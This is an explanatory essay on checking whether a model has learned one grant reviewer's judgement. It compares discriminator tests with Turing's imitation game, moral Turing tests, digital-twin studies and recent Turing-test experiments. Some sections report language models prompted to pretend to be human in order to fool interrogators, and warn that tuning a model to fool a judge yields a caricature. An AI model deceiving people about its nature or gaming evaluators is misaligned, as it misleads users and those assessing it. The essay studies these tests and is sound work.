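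All of this assumes that her rejections follow no pattern. If she rejects exactly the renewals that overspent their first grant, a discriminator that knows this can identify the copy, as it could the random model in the 70 per cent example.

### Noise or judgement

Even if nobody can find a pattern in her rejections, it is not obvious whether a model should reproduce them.

People are often inconsistent about difficult cases. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Six of the comparisons recurred throughout the study. They analysed the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, over up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison 6 to 20 per cent of the time. In a smaller study of kidney allocation, *On The Stability of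 Moral Preferences* (2024), 5 of 52 participants answered every repeated case the same way each time. On the controversial cases, individual stability ranged from 50 to 100 per cent.

One view is that this inconsistency is part of the person's judgement. Keswani and colleagues found more of it on comparisons participants found difficult, among people who weighed more factors, and, modestly, among people who took longer to answer. They conclude that it is more than random noise. If the reviewer wavers on renewals because they lie close to her line, a model that approves them all misses part of how she judges. She may also be working out her standards as she goes, so her later verdicts could reflect them better.

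The opposing view is that her judgement is the standard she is trying to apply, and tiredness and inattention only interfere with it. If someone showed her two contradictory verdicts on the same application, she would probably call one of them a mistake, and the applicant she rejected late on a Friday would certainly agree. On this view, the model that always approves has learned her judgement better than the copy, which has also learned her mistakes.

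The kidney data fit both views. Many participants relied on fewer factors in later sessions, which could mean that they were getting tired or that they had decided what mattered. Keswani and colleagues doubt that choices alone can settle this and recommend also collecting people's reasons. The reviewer could help by looking at her contradictory pairs. If she corrects one verdict, the difference was noise. If she says the application could have gone either way, a confident approval misrepresents her.

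Before running the test, the tester needs to decide whether the person's inconsistency is part of her judgement or noise. If it is part of her judgement, the model should match the spread of verdicts she gives. If it is noise, the model is better compared with her majority verdict over several readings, and simple agreement becomes a reasonable measure. A discriminator that sees only her single verdicts would penalise the model for being more consistent than she is.

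The funder can avoid some of this problem by keeping the model's probability separate from its decision. It can use the log-likelihood to check that the model gives renewals a 0.9 chance of the reviewer's approval, and then approve them all as a matter of policy. Rejecting one renewal in ten at random would match her approval rate but would be very hard to explain to applicants.

### Agreement measured against a retest

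People don't always answer the same question the same way twice, so researchers often compare a model's agreement with a person to the person's agreement with herself later. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, did this for 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each of them for about two hours, and a language model then used the transcript to predict the person's answers to other questions. The participants answered these questions themselves, then again two weeks later.

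The best-known result from the early version of this work is the simulations' score of 85 per cent on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. Brunet explains that this is 85 per cent of the rate at which participants matched their own answers when retested, so the raw agreement was lower. The current version uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gives raw figures.

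| Source of the predicted answers | Share matching the participant |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The same participant two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best of these simulations reaches 92 per cent when its score is divided by the retest figure. But giving everyone the most common answer reaches 75 per cent on the same scale, without using any information about the individual. A figure like 85 per cent therefore means little without the score of such a baseline.

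A model can also exceed the person's retest agreement. In the renewals example, the model that always approves would score 90/82, or 110 per cent. A retest also counts genuine changes of mind as inconsistency, which lowers the figure the model has to match.

Park and colleagues also tested whether their simulations reflected the individual by comparing them with a generic simulation that had no information about the person. The demographic simulations matched the generic one on 75 per cent of answers and the person on only 61 per cent. Simulations using interviews and surveys matched the generic one on 64 per cent and the person on 73 per cent. This comparison is much better evidence of fidelity than the 72.8 per cent alone. The funder could likewise check whether its model agrees more with the reviewer than with a model that has seen only the funder's guidelines.

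The extra information did not help with choices in economic games played for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations missed people's choices by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, about the same as predicting the group average for everyone (0.28). When people were retested, their choices differed from their original ones by 0.21. A model trained on other participants' choices reduced the error to 0.24, but only by giving nearly everyone the same answer, much like the model that approves every renewal.

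Peng and colleagues report weaker results from a broader test. They built "digital twins" by giving a language model a person's answers to over 500 questions, then compared twin and person in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They measured accuracy as one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. The twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.734 for a model with no personal information and 0.629 for random answers. Adding the 500 answers to a person's basic demographics made no significant difference to accuracy.

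They also measured correlation, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too. It averaged 0.20 with all the personal data, 0.145 with demographics only and 0.08 with no personal data. So the personal data helped to tell people apart, though not by much.

Accuracy and correlation measure different things, so a model can do better on one than on the other. In an example from the paper, one person rates a feeling at 2 out of 7 and another rates it at 4. Twins that both answer 3 are each one point off and show no difference between the two people. Twins that answer 3 and 5 are also each one point off, but they put the people in the right order. Similarly, a model that is consistently too generous might still rank applications as the reviewer does, which could be all the funder needs if it awards a fixed number of grants.

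The twins' answers were also less varied than the humans' in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Changing the underlying model did little to improve the results, and the highest average correlation Peng and colleagues obtained with any set-up was 0.23.

The two projects do not directly conflict. Park and colleagues mostly predicted answers to an established survey, while Peng and colleagues included many new questions, which a model could not answer from published findings. The novelty mattered, because the twins showed a well-known bias towards default options in its classic experiment but not in a new one. The funder's applications will also be new, so Peng and colleagues' weaker results are a useful warning. But the funder trains its model on hundreds of the reviewer's decisions on the same kind of case, whereas the twins had to generalise from a questionnaire to unrelated tasks.

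### When raters mistook style for ability

People can easily mistake similar style for similar ability. By 2023, several groups had trained small open models on ChatGPT's outputs, and some claimed to have nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained a series of such imitators for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. In blind comparisons, about 70 crowdworkers rated roughly 70 per cent of the imitators' outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

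On tests of factual knowledge and programming, however, training on broad collections of ChatGPT conversations brought no improvement over the original models, and more such training sometimes made them worse. In one published example, ChatGPT and an imitator both explain a machine-learning method with an overview followed by a list, but ChatGPT's explanation is mostly correct and the imitator's is wrong throughout. Raters who didn't know the subject, or didn't take the time to check, could judge the answers only by their presentation.

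Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a model only on ChatGPT's answers to one type of factual question, its accuracy on such questions rose sharply and approached ChatGPT's. This experiment is closer to the funder's project, which also imitates one source on one task.

Later work shows that imitation can transfer more than style. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on worked solutions from a better version of itself. Its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems rose from 62.6 to 74.2 per cent, close to its teacher's 74.8. They also counted how many problems a model could solve at least once in many attempts. This number rose meaningfully only when the teacher's solutions contained knowledge the student lacked. Otherwise, the student became more reliable on easier problems but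 did somewhat worse on the hardest.

*RLKD* (2025) cites a project in which 17,000 worked solutions brought a mid-sized model's performance on mathematics and programming close to that of OpenAI's o1-preview, a leading reasoning model of 2024. It also cites evidence that student models can copy the format of long reasoning and reach correct answers even when many of their steps are wrong.

Correctness can improve while the resemblance gets worse. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, studied six models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Their average accuracy rose from 85.7 to 90.0 per cent after this training. Their reasoning also became about as long as the teacher's overall, but its length varied less like the teacher's from problem to problem. The teacher wrote more on problems that take people longer, with a correlation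 of 0.64. For the students, this correlation fell from 0.53 before training to 0.34 after.

So the 2023 result no longer supports a general claim that imitators lack substance. It still shows that quality ratings from people who cannot check the content are poor evidence of anything beyond presentation.

### Designs that take the style out

To make the discriminator respond to judgement, the funder has to control for differences in prose. The three main ways to do this each involve a trade-off.

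The tester can show the discriminator only the verdict on each application, such as "approve", "reject" or a numerical score. This removes all traces of style, except perhaps a preference for certain numbers. It also removes the reasons, so when the applications from large universities are also the ones with pilot studies, a model that approves large universities looks the same as a reviewer who approves pilot studies. The test also needs many more cases.

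**Neutral prose.** A separate language model rewrites the model's and the reviewer's reasons in the same plain style, and it must not improve them. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), a paper on language models as judges, uses rewriting prompts with instructions to keep the core meaning and leave factual errors uncorrected. Without the second instruction, the rewriter might fix mistakes that distinguish the model from the reviewer.

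If the colleague can still tell the neutral versions apart, they differ in something beyond surface wording. That could be judgement, but the model might also just list more objections per application. If she can't tell them apart, the rewriter may have removed the distinctions she needed. For example, it could turn both "slightly underpowered" and "fatally underpowered" into "the sample is small", although only the second is clearly a reason to reject.

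A summary doesn't have to lose this much. When Park and colleagues replaced their interview transcripts with bullet points that dropped the speakers' own language, the simulations' accuracy on the General Social Survey fell only from 69.4 to 68.7 per cent. But a two-hour interview contains much more repetition than a two-line comment on a grant, so rewording the comment may lose more. The reviewer should read some of the neutral versions of her own comments and confirm that she still stands by them.

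The tester writes each judgement in both voices, which gives four combinations, and asks the colleague acting as discriminator whether each text is the reviewer's. The percentages below are invented and show how often the colleague answers yes.

| | In the reviewer's prose | In the model's prose |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's verdict and reasons | 80% | 40% |
| Model's verdict and reasons | 75% | 35% |

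An ordinary test uses only the top left and bottom right cells. The colleague would get 72.5 per cent right, and the funder might conclude that the model judges badly. In the full table, changing the prose moves her answers by 40 points and changing the judgement moves them by 5, so she is recognising the voice. With the prose held constant, her accuracy is only 52.5 per cent.

Producing the mixed cells requires a rewriter that can change the voice and keep the content. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) includes a prompt for a similar task. A language model receives one system's reasoning and a short sample of another system's writing, and has to rewrite the reasoning in the second system's voice with the same logic and final answer. The researchers had to reword the prompt for one of their models, which wasn't following it well, so the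 funder should check the rewritten comments before using them.

The mixed texts are also artificial, and if only they go through the rewriter, the colleague may learn to spot its habits. The tester should therefore rewrite the unmixed texts too, each in its own voice, but then the colleague no longer sees any of the reviewer's original comments. The design also needs more trials, and the most informative applications, those on which the two verdicts differ, may be a small share of the pile.

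A verdict can also be hard to separate from the style it is written in. When this reviewer writes "I would have liked to see the pilot data", her colleagues may know that she means it as a rejection. A rewriter that takes the sentence literally will turn it into a mild request, and the tester will have changed the judgement while trying to change only the style.

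## How the test compares with the Turing test

Turing's imitation game does not separate judgement from style. The interrogator may use anything a player types, so an odd turn of phrase can count as much as a bad argument. The game also has a different target and measure of success from the funder's test, and some results that people describe as passing the Turing test would be failures in the funder's test.

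### What Turing proposed

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) starts with a game played by a man, a woman and an interrogator in a separate room. The interrogator knows the other two only as X and Y, and asks them written questions to work out which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator get it wrong, while the woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth.

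A machine then takes the man's part. Turing asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as when a man and a woman play. His criterion therefore compares two error rates:

share of wrong decisions with the machine = share of wrong decisions with the man

A machine can meet this criterion without fooling interrogators in 50 per cent of games. If men fooled them in 30 per cent of games, a machine that did the same would match the men, even though interrogators were right 70 per cent of the time. Applying this criterion requires a second set of games with a human imitator, which most later Turing tests have left out.

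Later in the paper, Turing gives the woman's part to a man. People now usually use "the Turing test" to mean this version, in which a machine and a human both claim to be the human.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. The 70 per cent figure is the best-known number in the paper. It isn't part of the criterion, but people have often treated it as the pass mark. In 2014, for example, the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed because it had convinced 33 per cent of its judges. An interrogator who is right 70 per cent of the time still has an advantage of 20 percentage points over chance, four times the margin in the earlier example of an equivalence test.

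In the Turing test, the machine also has to hide some of its abilities. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player takes about 30 seconds to add two numbers and gets an answer that is off by 100. Whether or not Turing intended the error, a machine that always answered instantly and correctly would be recognized as a machine.

In another version in the paper, the target is a particular individual, though a computer rather than a person. Turing points out that a second computer with enough storage and speed could imitate the first so well that an interrogator could not tell them apart. This works because a table can describe the first computer completely, listing what it does next for every state and input. Nobody has such a table for the grant reviewer, so the funder has to train its model on examples and then find out how well it has learned.

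Turing had already described a simpler game in a 1948 report, which *Turing's First Imitation Game* (Temtsin and Bartneck, 2026) quotes in full. A rather poor chess player exchanges moves with an opponent in another room. The opponent is either a second poor player or a "paper machine", a chess program that a person works through by hand. Turing wrote that the first player may find it quite difficult to tell which opponent it is, and that he had done a version of the experiment himself.

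This game is closer to the funder's test than the 1950 game is, because a chess move is a decision about a case and contains no prose. Its result also depends on which human player is the reference. Temtsin and Bartneck cite evidence that weaker players rely more on searching through possible moves, and less on recognising familiar positions, than stronger players do. They argue that choosing poor players made the human's thinking more comparable to the machine's. A strong player would probably have been easier to tell from the paper machine.

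### Testing experts and moral judgement

In the early 1970s the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby used the test to check PARRY, his program that simulated one kind of person, a patient with paranoia, in typed interviews. Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, reported that neither psychiatrists nor computer scientists could distinguish it from real patients. Each judge read one interview with a patient and one with PARRY. By Colby's figures, 21 of 41 psychiatrists (51 per cent) and 32 of 67 computer scientists (48 per cent) correctly identified which was which. Some popular accounts, such as that on the website History of Information, attribute the 48 per cent to a group of 33 psychiatrists, which seems to confuse the groups.

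Colby wanted to validate a model of paranoia, so he tested for likeness to a paranoid patient rather than for general intelligence. That likeness was fairly easy to achieve. Paranoid patients may dodge a question or suddenly change the subject, so a program that fails to understand a question can seem to be showing a symptom. The judges couldn't ask their own questions, and with only 41 answers, the psychiatrists' true accuracy could have been anywhere from about 36 to 66 per cent. Colby's group later had judges rate the interviews on scales such as suspiciousness, because the builder of a simulation learns very little from a judge's wrong guess about the source that would help improve it.

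Judges in a blinded comparison can also rate the answers without guessing which came from the machine. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues published an evaluation of MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics. For each of ten meningitis cases they collected ten treatment plans: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient actually received, and plans from five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student. Eight outside specialists then rated the plans without knowing whose they were. They found 65 per cent of MYCIN's plans acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for the five faculty specialists and 30 per cent for the student.

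These evaluators hid who wrote each plan, as the Turing test would, but asked whether the plan was good rather than who wrote it. MYCIN could have earned its 65 per cent while prescribing quite differently from every doctor at Stanford, so the result is good evidence that it was competent but almost no evidence that it prescribed as they did. Similarly, if the funder asked a panel to rate the model's verdicts alongside the reviewer's, it would learn how good the verdicts were but almost nothing about whether the model judged as the reviewer did.

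In 2003, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum proposed a test that returned to identification, with stricter judges. A computer plays against an elite scientist, such as a member of the United States National Academy of Sciences. Another member from the same field poses problems, asks both players for explanations and theories, and then tries to identify the colleague. The computer passes if the judge does no better than chance. Feigenbaum's judge, like the reviewer's colleague, knows the work well enough to question a bad answer. However, a computer far better than any academy member would fail, because the judge could tell it apart from the scientist.

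Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser had met this difficulty three years earlier in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent*. They considered a *moral Turing test*, which limits the conversation to morality. Since a machine might talk well about ethics and act badly, they also considered showing the interrogator pairs of descriptions, one of a human's action and one of the machine's, with anything that identified the agent removed. But a machine that always behaved better than people would be easy to spot, so they suggested asking which agent was *less moral*. The machine passes if the interrogator doesn't pick it more often than the human, so it can pass even if it is obviously not human, as long as it behaves well.

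In *Against the Moral Turing Test* (2016), Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz rejected moral tests based on imitation. They argued that such tests are open to deception, can let inadequate reasoning through, and may accept a machine's conduct even when it is capable of better. They recommended *verification* instead, designing the system so that people can inspect its reasoning and rely on it to predict what the system will do.

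The worries about deception and reasoning apply to the funder too. The worry about worse conduct applies only if the funder wants better decisions than the reviewer's, in which case the model shouldn't be tested against her decisions. Verification would help where someone can specify what good reasoning looks like, but the funder turned to a discriminator because the reviewer's standards are partly unwritten. The funder could still check the model's reasoning for things the reviewer would certainly reject, such as a preference for applicants from large universities.

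In a 2024 experiment, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked 299 American adults to judge both the quality and the source of moral judgements. The participants read pairs of passages explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong, one written by a person and one by the language model GPT-4. Before they knew that a computer was involved, they rated GPT-4's passages higher on almost every quality, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. When told that a computer had written one passage in each pair, the participants identified it significantly more often than chance. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 had failed the test, possibly because its answers seemed too good. The same answers would probably have passed if the participants had been asked Allen, Varner and Zinser's question about which agent was less moral.

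### The two tests side by side

| | Turing's 1950 game | A test of learned judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A woman in the first version, a man in the later one | A stated person, group or trainer |
| Discriminator | An average interrogator | Someone or something that knows how the reference decides |
| Freedom to ask questions | Any question, in writing | Usually a fixed set of cases, though the tester may let the discriminator add some |
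| Role of deception | The machine has to pretend to be something it isn't | The model only gives verdicts, and the tester hides the source |
| Criterion | Interrogators err as often as they do with a human imitator | The discriminator's advantage stays within a margin fixed beforehand |
| Conclusion sought | An answer to a question that replaces "Can machines think?" | The model's verdicts are like the reference's |

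Turing had reasons for wanting ordinary interrogators. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, suggests that Turing thought experts were biased against machines, because people are less inclined to see intelligence in behaviour that they can explain and predict. He also wanted the test to show that general opinion about machines had changed. Neither reason matters to the funder, whose colleague needs to be an expert on the reviewer. (Mitropolsky and colleagues' generalised version of the game doesn't require any of the players to be human.)

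Judges can do much better when they are able to ask questions. When Zhang and colleagues showed people recorded conversations, they distinguished humans from language models with an average accuracy of only 57 per cent. In a separate experiment, judges questioned a human and GPT-3.5 live, for up to twenty exchanges, and identified them correctly every time. Those judges could also choose the topic and compare two sets of answers, so the questioning may not explain the whole difference. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and newer ones have passed as human under live questioning. The funder could come closest to live questioning by letting the colleague write an application designed to distinguish the reviewer from the model.

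A model can also fail the Turing test because it won't lie. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, the cognitive scientist Cameron Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models". A model that always admitted to being a machine would lose every game, whatever its other abilities, but it could pass the funder's test because nobody asks it who it is.

### Chosen as the human in 73 per cent of games

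The strongest results on the three-party game come from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). Interrogators chatted with a person and a language model on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. The participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, played 1,023 games in all.

Some of the models had a *persona prompt*, an instruction to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The others got only some background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that interrogators could spot a bad imitation.

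| Program | Share of games in which interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with the persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

Jones and Bergen then repeated the experiment with fifteen-minute games and 205 online workers. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5, which interrogators chose as the human in 59 per cent of games. LLaMa stayed at 56 per cent, and ELIZA fell to 17 per cent.

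The 73 per cent result does not show that GPT-4.5 was indistinguishable from the people it played against. When two sources are truly indistinguishable, no method of guessing can be right more than half the time on average. Interrogators picked out the real person in only 27 per cent of the games, so an observer who reversed each interrogator's answer would have been right in 73 per cent.

The interrogators therefore responded to a real difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Accuracy well below one half is as much evidence of a difference as accuracy equally far above it.

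Jones and Bergen answer this objection by arguing that people also differ in how human they seem, so interrogators might well prefer one of two real people. That is true of any particular pair, but if the tester picked both players at random from the same group, the player in each position would win half of the games on average. An unusually convincing person might win 73 per cent against the rest. GPT-4.5 may therefore resemble such a person, but it doesn't behave like a random member of the group.

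The reply doesn't help the funder, whose reference is one individual. Suppose the colleague sees pairs of comments, one by the reviewer and one by the model, and mistakes the model's for the reviewer's 73 per cent of the time. This could happen if the reviewer often complains about small control groups and the model complains about them in every rejection. The model would then be a caricature that fits the colleague's idea of the reviewer better than her own comments do. A funder that counted only how often the model fooled someone would prefer this caricature to an exact copy, which would fool the colleague half the time.

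The average score can be 50 per cent even when there is a difference, if some interrogators are reliably right and others reliably wrong. LLaMa's 56 per cent is an average of 45 per cent among the undergraduates and 65 per cent among the online workers, who chose it over the real person significantly more often than chance. If the scores had been 35 and 65 per cent in two groups of equal size, the average would have been 50 per cent, although both groups had responded to a real difference. The tester should therefore report results separately for each discriminator or kind of discriminator, as long as there are enough trials.

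If the colleague can't tell the model from the reviewer, she may not be trying. To check, the funder could add verdicts from a deliberately poor imitator, such as a model that has read only the application form, to play the role ELIZA played in the experiment. If she can't pick those out either, the funder has learned nothing from the test about the better model. If she can, she can detect at least a large difference, though she may still miss a subtle one.

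### A misleading cue in Finland

Segersven and Henttonen (2026, *Cultural Competence in Context*) ran a similar test in Finnish. They expected the model to fail because it would have seen much less Finnish than English in training, and because everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Each of the 36 participants questioned another participant and ChatGPT 5.2, which the researchers had asked to write its own instructions for passing as a human. Of the participants, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

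The model passed because the result did not differ significantly from chance, the criterion the researchers had set in advance. That is a weak standard with only 36 games, which are far too few to reliably detect a modest advantage over chance.

The participants' reasons are more informative than the total. They also guessed after every question, making 178 guesses, and explained each one. The researchers sorted the guesses by the kind of clue and scored each kind as right guesses minus wrong guesses, divided by all guesses, including undecided ones. Guesses based on what participants knew about language models scored +0.29, those based on signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, scored +0.14, and those based on language scored −0.35. The overall score was −0.02.

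In 23 cases, participants took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. Treating colloquial language as a sign of the *machine* would have turned the 15 wrong answers into right ones, at the cost of the 2 right ones. The score near zero therefore seems to conceal useful clues that participants read in opposite directions. (The researchers classified the reasons afterwards and often disagreed at first about where a guess belonged, so the scores are approximate.)

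The model's instructions were to use everyday expressions and incomplete sentences, and it apparently did so more than the real Finns. Segersven and Henttonen note that in earlier games, where one human imitated another, language had consistently been the most accurate clue. A discriminator's experience with one kind of imitator can therefore mislead her about another. The reviewer's colleague might be good at recognising when a junior reviewer has copied her friend's manner, and that experience might lead her to misjudge a model.

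They conclude that the Turing test measures whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular social world. They describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which the model knew the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training, which shows that the test can distinguish knowing a group's vocabulary from having its experience. On this view, the discriminator should ask about the parts of a reviewer's work that seldom appear in writing, such as what makes her uneasy about an application that meets every formal requirement.

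### One person as the target

Wellyanto and colleagues devised the *Personal Imitation Game*, a guessing game among friends that combines Turing's three-party arrangement with a single named target. They first ran it with people only, one friend imitating another, to get the human comparison that Turing's criterion requires. Interrogators found the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds (57 per cent), so the impersonators succeeded in 43 per cent.

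They then tested the system that imitated one of the authors. Interrogators chose it in 7 of 10 rounds against one of his friends, who was also pretending to be him. Against the author himself, it succeeded in 7 of the 20 rounds described earlier, or 35 per cent. Applying Turing's criterion would mean comparing that 35 per cent with the human impersonators' 43 per cent. The two figures are close, but they come from different groups of friends, and the people being imitated were different.

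Neither the 7 out of 10 nor the author's 13 wins in 20 rounds differs significantly from chance. The 95 per cent interval around the author's result runs from about 43 to 82 per cent. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a nearly perfect imitation, where interrogators would choose the system over the real man slightly more than half the time, from a poor one, where they would recognise him four times out of five.

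Wellyanto and colleagues treat beating a human impersonator, beating the author and being indistinguishable from him as three different claims. An impressionist may imitate a politician far better than the politician's friends could, and still be told apart from the politician every time. So if the funder's model imitates the reviewer better than her colleagues can, that may only mean that her colleagues are bad at imitating her.

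The interviews after the games suggest that the system was partly a caricature. Friends complained that it used too many emojis and gave the same greeting three times in the same format. One noticed that it had not reacted when he called it incompetent, whereas the author would have "pushed back". The emojis are a matter of style, but how the author responds to a situation is closer to judgement. Wellyanto and colleagues think the instruction to stay on topic may have discouraged the system from disagreeing.

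The interrogators in these rounds believed both players were human, and only 6 of the 20 said afterwards that they had suspected an AI. This is closer to Turing's first version than most modern tests are, because his interrogator was looking for a woman, not a machine. The funder can likewise choose whether to tell the colleague that one of the sources is a model. If she knows, she may look for signs of a machine instead of asking what the reviewer would have decided.

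### French's subcognitive questions

Some classic objections to the Turing test lose their force when the test is for likeness rather than intelligence. Others become more serious or suggest how to run the test. Ned Block's objection is about how the machine produces its answers, since it could pass by looking up stored replies. The psychologist Robert French was concerned with what the interrogator can ask.

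In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, published in 1990, French argued that the test is too hard in a way that has little to do with intelligence. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human thinking rests on a vast number of associations below the level of awareness, which people acquire by living in human bodies and human societies.
2. Some questions expose these associations without having a right answer. The interrogator might ask how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, or measure how much faster a player recognises the word "butter" after seeing "bread".
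3. The interrogator can put such questions to a sample of people beforehand and see whose answers in the game fit theirs.
4. A machine that has not lived as people do will not fit, however intelligent it may be.
5. So the test can detect only intelligence that has grown out of human experience.

Turing had partly anticipated the conclusion. He called it a very strong objection that machines might think very differently from people, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could still play the game well. His reply defends the test as a sufficient sign of intelligence but concedes French's point that an intelligent machine might fail it.

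The fourth step has become much less secure. In 2001 the computer scientist Peter Turney replied to French with a simple program that estimated associations from how often words occurred together on web pages. Its answers to French's rating questions resembled people's, although it had no experience of the world. Language models learn from far more text. Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was among the least effective ways to identify a model, and they suggest this is because the training data contain so much writing about them. The rock-climbing test suggests the opposite, so the step may still hold for experience that people rarely put into words. Reaction times could also still give a model away, unless the tester hides them.

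French's complaint about the test does not apply when the funder wants a copy of one reviewer's judgement. The reviewer has her own associations from years of reading applications, and a model that lacks them has missed part of what it was meant to learn. The tester could use French's method by asking her in advance to rate, from 0 to 10, how reassuring she finds a pilot study with eleven patients, or how worrying she finds a team that has never worked together. The model would rate the same items. The method is useful here because her answers might reveal standards that she has never written down and that few of her past verdicts depended on.

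The questions have to concern grants. Asking her and the model to rate "Flugblogs" as a cereal name might expose the model at once, but the funder has no reason to care how they differ on that. French assumed the interrogator could use any difference, whereas the funder has to decide which differences count as judgement.

### Hayes and Ford's objections

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that AI researchers should abandon the Turing test. They said that imitating human conversation is a poor goal for AI because it helps neither to explain intelligence nor to build machines that extend human abilities. They found the standard biased towards one species, and circular because "human conversational competence" was defined only as passing the test. They also criticised the experiment because it looks for the absence of a difference, so its result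 depends on the judge's skill, and because Turing described so many variants that it was unclear what the experiment was.

Gonçalves replies that Hayes and Ford misread a thought experiment as a plan for a practical one. He argues that Turing used the game to illustrate what digital computers could do, and varied it to respond to particular critics. Turing had been content with chess as a first test until the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist Michael Polanyi raised objections in 1949. These critics demanded mastery of language, so in Gonçalves's view Turing could hardly be blamed for the human bias of that standard.

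This is a fairly persuasive defence of Turing's paper, though Turing also wrote of waiting until the end of the century and then "doing the experiment". It doesn't help anyone who runs the test. The funder needs a practical experiment, so the complaints about design apply in full. The funder can deal with the variants by fixing the protocol in advance, but the dependence on the judge is harder to remove. With a margin and enough trials, the funder can replace "we found no difference" with "this colleague's advantage is below five points", but the claim is still about the one colleague who acted as judge.

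The charge of bias and circularity largely doesn't apply if the aim is to resemble the reviewer, because she is then the right standard. Whether imitation is a good goal is something the funder has to decide before it starts. If it wants to fund projects that succeed, it should follow up the projects and measure their success, even if the best model for that purpose often disagrees with her.

Gonçalves also reports that Turing, in a 1951 radio talk, warned against arranging a machine's education so that it automatically grew into a form its makers had intended, which he called "a gross form of cheating". Gonçalves infers that a machine qualifies for the test only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. On this reading, a persona prompt that researchers selected because it did well in a trial run would be questionable, though Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some form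 of programming or instruction. The funder can't adopt the rule unchanged, because it trains its model to decide as the reviewer does. It can still distinguish training the model on her decisions from adjusting it until her colleague stops noticing the difference between its decisions and hers.

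## Who or what does the discriminating

A score of 50 per cent doesn't show whether the comments carry no information about their source (a failure of encoding) or carry information that the reviewer's colleague didn't use (a failure of readout). For example, the colleague may be attending to the tone and miss that the model never objects to a budget. A failure of readout lasts only until someone looks more carefully, perhaps an applicant who notices that inflated budgets now get through.

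To find out whether the colleague missed the information or the comments never contained it, the tester has to give the same comments to other discriminators. If one of them reliably succeeds, the colleague missed it. If they all fail, it becomes more plausible that the comments never contained it, though another discriminator might still succeed.

### People and models reading the same answers

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, ran this kind of comparison on answers to short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding. Each story ends with a question about what a character thinks or intends. The researchers paired a person's answer with a language model's answer to the same question, making 119 pairs with GPT-4 and 120 with GPT-5. They showed one pair to each of 3,824 people, half of whom had to pick the human's answer and half the AI's. GPT-4 and GPT-5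 did the same task on the pairs that contained their own answers.

The study measures success by *d'* ("d-prime"), which separates an interrogator's ability to tell the sources apart from any habit of choosing the first answer. A hit is saying "first" when the target was first, and a false alarm is saying "first" when it was second. The formula is

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. With 80 per cent hits and 40 per cent false alarms, d' is 0.84 + 0.25, or about 1.1. An interrogator who always says "first" has equal rates and a d' of 0. A negative value means that the interrogator tends to pick the wrong answer.

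Zhao and colleagues calculated d' for each pair from eight judgements per task. They used a correction that keeps perfect scores finite, so even a flawless interrogator would score only about 2.56. The percentages below are rough conversions that allow for this ceiling.

| Interrogator and task | Pairs with GPT-4's answers | Pairs with GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| People, finding the AI's answer | 1.36 (about 77% right) | 0.77 (about 66%) |
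| People, finding the human's answer | 1.10 (about 72%) | 0.27 (about 55%) |
| The model itself, finding the AI's answer | 0.79 (about 64%) | 2.09 (about 91%) |
| The model itself, finding the human's answer | −1.11 (about 29%) | 2.01 (about 90%) |

To see how much information the answers contained, the researchers also trained simple statistical models on twelve features of the text, such as length, typing errors and punctuation. These models separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98.3 per cent accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5 per cent.

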